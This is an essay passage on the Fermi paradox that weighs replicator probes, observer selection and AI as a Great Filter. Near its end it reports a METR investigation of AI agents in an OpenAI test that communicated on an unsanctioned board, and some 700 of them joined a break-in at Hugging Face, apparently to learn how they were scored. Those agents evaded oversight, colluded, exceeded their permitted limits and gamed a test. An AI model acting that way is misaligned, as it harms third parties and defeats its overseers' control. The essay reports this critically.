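Kipping's work on replicators that cross between galaxies makes the problem harder for anyone who thinks civilizations are common. For any given galaxy, he calculates *X*, the expected number of outbreaks that began early enough and close enough to have reached it by now. The chance that it has escaped them all is e⁻ˣ, so the fraction of galaxies already filled is:

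*f* = 1 − e⁻ˣ

Half of all galaxies are full when *X* is 0.69, and 99.9% are full when *X* is 6.9. *X* is proportional to how often outbreaks start, so a tenfold increase in that rate takes the universe from half full to almost completely full.

In a universe that didn't expand, the part of *X* due to probes arriving from other galaxies would be:

*X* = (π/3) *n λ u*³ *T*⁴

Here *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, *λ* the rate at which each galaxy produces outbreaks, *u* the speed of the probes and *T* the time since outbreaks first became possible. Because speed is cubed, probes ten times as fast need only a thousandth as many outbreaks to fill the same share of space, so Kipping's threshold falls about a thousandfold when he raises the speed from a tenth of light speed to nearly light speed.

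In his fuller calculation, which includes the expansion of the universe, the slower probes fill half the universe if outbreaks start at a rate of 1.1 per ten million galaxies per billion years. That is about one outbreak per million galaxies over the 9.3 billion years in which he allows them. He also tries a more cautious starting date. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has five planets smaller than Earth, so rocky planets existed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old. Adding the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce us gives a start 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Even with that later start, one outbreak per 240,000 galaxies is enough to fill half the universe.

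Gilster's guess looks very demanding given these numbers. If a typical galaxy has had between 5 million and 50 million short-lived civilizations, one outbreak per million galaxies means one for every 5 to 50 trillion civilizations. To keep most of the universe empty, the share that releases aggressive probes must be even smaller. It's hard to believe that a social or political danger would prevent this so reliably. A physical obstacle to building the probes could explain the emptiness, and so could intelligence being so rare that these trillions of civilizations never existed.

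### What an untouched galaxy can tell us

All this seems to favour Godier, but our position as observers complicates it. Video Highlight's *The Fermi Paradox Has An Incredibly Simple Solution*, a machine-made summary of an earlier video by Kipping, reports his argument that we could only have arisen in a galaxy that nobody had overrun. We should be no more surprised to live in an untouched galaxy than to live on a planet with water. Even if replicators had taken over 99.99% of galaxies, every observer like us would find their own galaxy intact.

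The argument applies only to explanations in which the visitors prevent observers from arising. Friendly colonists, or probes that mined a few asteroids and left the planets alone, wouldn't have stopped us from existing, so we could have found ourselves in a galaxy full of them. Their apparent absence is therefore still evidence for rarity, but we can learn little from the absence of lethal visitors about how common those are elsewhere.

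In his 2026 paper, Kipping shows that even this depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. All of them live in untouched regions, so the fact that we do too is almost no evidence of how much of the universe has been filled.

The self-indication assumption instead gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers it implies. Kipping assumes that observers become more common in proportion to the outbreak rate *λ*, because both depend on how often technological life appears. The number of observers who still have somewhere to live is then proportional to *λ* exp(−*X*), where *X*, as above, equals *kλ* for a constant *k*. This number is largest when *X* equals 1, at which point about 63% of galaxies are already full.

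That figure assumes that a fixed share of civilizations cause outbreaks. If the share can also vary, the same rule favours a universe crowded with civilizations that never release probes. Kipping thinks such a crowded universe conflicts with the silence, and he sees this as tacit support for outbreaks, though he admits that something else could be keeping observers scarce. Whether the share is fixed or not, the self-indication assumption counts against Godier's answer, because a universe where intelligence is rare has few observers. Philosophers haven't agreed on which assumption to use.

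Looking at other galaxies avoids some of this difficulty, since we can see them whether or not anyone could live there. A civilization that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release the energy as heat, so the galaxy would look too bright in infrared. In *Where are the aliens?*, Anders Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris (2018) about a survey that looked for such galaxies and found some peculiar ones, but none that matched. Sandberg, speaking off the cuff, said the survey covered 500,000 galaxies, but the survey team reported about 100,000.

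Even 100,000 galaxies are a smaller sample than they appear. At the density Kipping assumes, they would fill a sphere about 440 million light-years in radius. Probes that left at his earliest date and travelled at a tenth of light speed would by now have filled a region about 1.4 billion light-years in radius, so neighbouring galaxies tend to be overrun together or spared together. We must be in a spared region, so most of the galaxies near us would probably be spared too, even if probes had overrun half the universe. The survey also couldn't detect replicators that leave most of a galaxy's stars shining normally.

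The speed of the probes matters as well, because we can see a transformed galaxy only after its light reaches us and before the probes do. For a galaxy *d* light-years away and probes travelling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, ignoring the expansion of space, that period lasts:

*d*(1/*v* − 1) years

Probes crossing 100 million light-years at a tenth of light speed would arrive 900 million years after the first light from the transformed galaxy. At 99% of light speed, they would arrive only about a million years after it. A search that finds nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against slow replicators in the region it covers, but fast ones could already be on their way from galaxies that still look normal to us.

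## Artificial intelligence as the cause of the silence

### Three different claims

Anyone who could launch replicators would probably also have advanced AI, so AI is a natural candidate for the cause of the silence. But the claim that AI explains the Fermi paradox could mean any of three things, and each predicts different observations.

People who attribute the silence to artificial intelligence may mean that a civilization's own AI destroys it. If nothing survives, we should expect the galaxy to contain ruins and, very occasionally, radio signals that stop after a century or two, but we shouldn't expect visitors.

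They may instead mean that the AI outlives its makers and spreads, destroying others. In that case we should expect to find machines in the Solar System or see their effects on other galaxies, unless we live somewhere they haven't reached. Mark Bailey, quoted in Futurism's *Filter This*, thinks finding an alien AI with no trace of biological makers "would certainly move the needle".

The claim that AI causes the silence may also mean that older machines attack a civilization because it is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities. Godier's police probe is an example. If this is right, the sky should be quiet right up to the attack, and there should be hidden hardware near every planet where an AGI might appear. AI also could not always end in total ruin, because whoever controls the hardware must have survived.

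### Godier on AI

Godier has covered AI several times, but his conclusions are hard to establish. SFcrowsnest's *Does an inevitable A.I. Singularity explain the Fermi Paradox?* introduces his undated video about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. The site suggests that civilizations might then give up their bodies, live as digital beings and leave no trace, though this may not match Godier's argument. Digital beings would still need computers and power, so their silence is as hard to explain as that of an AI that had replaced its makers.

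In June 2026, Godier released *Is Transhumanism the Great Filter?* Transhumanism is the use of technology to alter human bodies and minds, and the Great Filter is Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads between stars. Godier's answer isn't clear from the title. On Event Horizon in September 2025, he interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, about losing control of AI. Godier doesn't necessarily share the views behind Hendrycks's warnings.

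*Fermi Paradox: The AI Farm Hypothesis* may not be Godier's video. It is listed among similar videos on a download page for *where is everyone?*, one of his compilations with Stephen Webb, but the listing doesn't include a channel name.

### Garrett's race between AI and space travel

Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI develops much faster than space travel. Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, assumes that other civilizations arise in our galaxy and all develop AI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human abilities, might arrive within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take centuries. Until then, the whole species would live on one planet with a technology that could kill everybody.

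He describes two ways this could happen. Rival groups might hand military decisions to AI, which could escalate a conflict into nuclear war before anyone could stop it. Or an ASI might decide that living things use too much energy and space, and release an engineered virus.

Garrett thinks settling several planets would help, because if disaster struck one, the others could survive and learn from it. This would protect better against a war than against a hostile ASI. Radio signals reach Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, and a commenter on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) pointed out that superintelligent machines could reach a colony before its settlers did.

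If AI usually wins the race, Garrett estimates that a civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation, which estimates how many such civilizations exist in the galaxy at one time:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*ₜ × *L*

The first three terms are the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets and the number of suitable planets per system, which multiply to about 0.1 per year. The next three are the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and technology. Nobody knows these values, and Garrett uses an optimistic combined value of 0.1. That gives *N* = 0.01*L*, or one to two civilizations. In an article for The Conversation, he shortened the lifetime to less than 100 years. He counted from 1960, when humans could first exchange signals between stars, to an estimated arrival of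 ASI in 2040, and those 80 years would give *N* = 0.8.

These numbers fit the lack of signals, but so do many others. If life, intelligence and technology are a thousand times rarer than Garrett assumes, an average of only 0.1 civilizations would exist at a time even if each lasted 10,000 years, and AI would not be needed to explain the silence.

His optimistic values also make the absence of visitors harder to explain. They imply that a new civilization arises every century, which gives the same total of 50 million past civilizations as Gilster's guess, however briefly each one lasted.

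Bailey had already reached a similar conclusion by elimination in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023). He argues that natural disasters rarely threaten a whole species, that climate change is slow enough to allow a response, and that we have so far survived nuclear weapons. He considers AI harder to control and less well understood. But he rejects the possibility that life rarely begins because it would make Earth special, which ignores the observer selection effect.

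### The machines should be visible too

Hanson made the main objection, writing that the disaster that stops everyone "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis (2015) develops this objection in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, arguing that an AI that kills its makers and then spreads between the stars is the kind of lasting, expanding life whose absence the Great Filter is meant to explain.

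A formula that Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, takes from Vilhelm Verendel and Olle Häggström makes this clearer. The expected number of civilizations that colonize the galaxy is:

*Npq*

Here *N* is the number of planets where life could start, *p* the chance that a given one produces a civilization like ours, and *q* the chance that such a civilization goes on to colonize the galaxy. With Garrett's optimistic values, *Np* is about 50 million, so *q* must be below 1 in 50 million for the expected number of colonizers to be less than one. An AI that replaces its makers and expands counts toward *q* just as human settlers would, so the makers' deaths do not lower it.

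Lewis concludes that the more confident we are that the Great Filter lies ahead of us, the less we should believe that an expanding AI is the main danger ahead. He allows that AI could still be a serious danger, because intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the development of AI. The sky would look just as empty in that case.

The observer selection effect weakens this objection more for a lethal AI that would have reached Earth than for machines we could see at work in other galaxies.

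Garrett partly concedes the point. He writes that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and takes their absence as further evidence of a filter. In Centauri Dreams, Gilster replied that a 100-to-200-year window may apply to biological civilizations, but that we should also be able to detect the machines that replace them. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly argues that we must explain the absence of the machines as well as their makers.

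### How the machines might escape notice

The simplest reply is that the AI dies too. In his article for The Conversation, Garrett imagines a war between autonomous systems that destroys civilization, "including the AI systems themselves". The AI's destruction is plausible if it still depends on people to run its power stations and chip factories, but less so for the ASI with the virus. A virus leaves the power stations standing, and a machine that could plan its makers' extinction would presumably secure its own electricity first. Garrett's argument therefore explains the silence best when the AI is not very capable.

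The war would also have to prevent civilization from ever recovering. A planet may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so survivors who rebuild could try again. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting past AI. After 22 attempts, about 90% of such planets would have had at least one success. To explain the silence, the war must kill everyone or leave a lasting obstacle to rebuilding, such as exhausted fuel supplies.

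Another reply is that the AI survives but does not spread through the galaxy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Lewis's essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, suggested an AI that takes control of its own reward signal and pursues nothing else. The astronomer Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations guided by rational AI would lose interest in galactic expansion if their main motives for it were prestige and romance.

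This reply requires an AI with a reason to kill its makers but no reason to go any further. Garrett's ASI kills to save energy and space, and there is far more of both around other stars. Even an AI with modest needs might want a backup elsewhere, as Sergey Ivliev argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. That much sunlight crosses a square kilometre of space near Earth in about nine hours. Ivliev says that sending backups is rational if:

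*pV* > *c*

In this formula, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value the civilization puts on its survival, and *c* is the resources needed to make the backups. Because *c* is tiny, even a small risk justifies making them.

Ivliev's formula leaves out the danger from the backups themselves. A copy light-years away might change its goals and return as a rival, which an AI that had overthrown its own makers would have reason to consider. Let *s* be the chance that a backup would save the AI in a catastrophe and *r* the chance that sending backups leads to its destruction. The condition then becomes:

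(*ps* − *r*)*V* > *c*

If *r* is larger than *ps*, the AI should stay at home, no matter how few resources the probes require. Staying is then a reasonable choice, but it explains the silence only if every surviving AI makes it.

The machines might also be active but hard for us to recognize. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, gives a very different answer from his earlier paper: civilizations may be common and long-lived but soon move on to technologies we can't detect. In his model, a civilization's technology grows exponentially at rate *α*. It becomes detectable at level *K*ₘᵢₙ and undetectable again at *K*ₘₐₓ, so we can detect it for a time:

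*τ* = (1/*α*) ln(*K*ₘₐₓ/*K*ₘᵢₙ)

Garrett assumes that *K*ₘₐₓ is a million times *K*ₘᵢₙ, which is about 20 doublings, so the detectable period is about 20 times the technology's doubling time. We have 2,000 years to notice a civilization whose technology doubles every century, but only 20 if it doubles every year, as might happen with self-improving AI.

He notes that searches would tend to find civilizations that grow slowly, and this effect can be large. Suppose 99 civilizations double their technology every year and one does so every century. The fast ones are detectable for 20 years each, or 1,980 years in total, while the slow one is detectable for 2,000 years. A few slow civilizations could therefore make up for the brief visibility of the rest.

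The model also explains the lack of radio signals better than the lack of waste heat. Radio may become obsolete, but heavy energy use still produces waste heat, which Garrett recommends looking for. Ivliev expects quieter expansion, by small probes that stay dormant for long periods and, like a Bracewell probe, could already be here unnoticed. But in that case, an AI that ruined its makers would have to disturb the rest of the galaxy very little.

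One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* challenged its argument by supposing that AI expands at 99.9% of the speed of light. It would then cross the galaxy only a century behind its own light, and few civilizations would see it coming. Another answered that if such expansion were common, it would have filled the available space long ago, and most civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do.

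Another comment described "The Berzerker's Garden", in which the galaxy's first lasting civilization has hidden outposts in the crust of every planet. The outposts destroy any newcomer that is willing and able to remake the galaxy, perhaps after a warning. This would explain why no later AI has spread, but it has the same weakness as Godier's police probe, because the first civilization spread yet remains invisible.

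### Should we build AI faster?

Naudé, an economist, assumes that other civilizations exist. If AI on Earth is likely to develop into AGI and eventually colonize the galaxy, he argues, the same should happen elsewhere, and some civilizations may have a head start of millions of years. Any advanced alien we meet is therefore likely to be an AGI. He thinks it would be dangerous, either because it fears us, as in the dark forest hypothesis, or because it wants to take resources before others do.

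He supports the dark forest argument with a simple game. Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and a civilization at Proxima Centauri that hears a broadcast can reply, ignore it or strike. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the aliens by removing a possible future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens would therefore strike if they heard a broadcast, so Earth should stay silent.

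This result follows from the chosen payoffs, under which the aliens lose nothing by striking and place no value on conversation. If they valued talking even slightly more than removing the threat, they would reply. Naudé also admits that the argument may be a projection of human fears onto machines. AIs haven't gone through our evolution and might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another.

He recommends speeding up AI development because we may need an AGI to detect an alien one and defend ourselves. In a footnote, he argues that humanity may eventually be driven extinct by an alien AI if it has no AGI of its own, and that having one offers "at least a small probability of survival".

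That comparison leaves out the option of building AGI later and more carefully, which his own figures support. He cites Hanson's estimate that we should meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance that it would arrive in any given century would be 1 in 5 million. Considering only these two dangers, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a fatal AI disaster by more than 0.00002 percentage points. This generously assumes that an AGI built a century earlier would be certain to save us.

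A hidden neighbour could attack much sooner. But if it had a lead of a million years, building AGI 20 years earlier would close only 0.002% of the gap. Those 20 years might matter if technology eventually reaches a limit, so that latecomers can catch up, and if the AGI is aligned with human goals. Naudé himself stresses that nobody has solved the alignment problem.

The recommendation also fits poorly with his other advice. He suggests we stay radio-silent and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, yet he wants economic growth to continue until we can expand into the galaxy. If older machines attack civilizations that are about to build AGI, hurrying would only make the attack come sooner. His call for more research on the Fermi paradox has none of these problems.

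### What the berserkers add

Saberhagen's berserkers illustrate two ideas in arguments about AI risk. They pursue a destructive goal without limit, and they keep going after everyone who might have stopped them is dead. The stories can't show that either is likely, because Saberhagen decided what his machines would do. They can also mislead, since berserkers kill on their builders' orders. People who worry about misaligned AI are more often concerned about harm that nobody ordered, from a machine with an ordinary task and a badly chosen goal. The deaths of the berserkers' own builders are closer to that kind of harm.

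One source of evidence about real systems is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. According to a passage quoted on a LessWrong page about the report, one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. The incident shows that real AI agents can cooperate to cause harm nobody requested while pursuing a narrow goal, but not that they want to destroy anyone or could survive without human-run computers.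 The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, and they warn that these tools were often unreliable.
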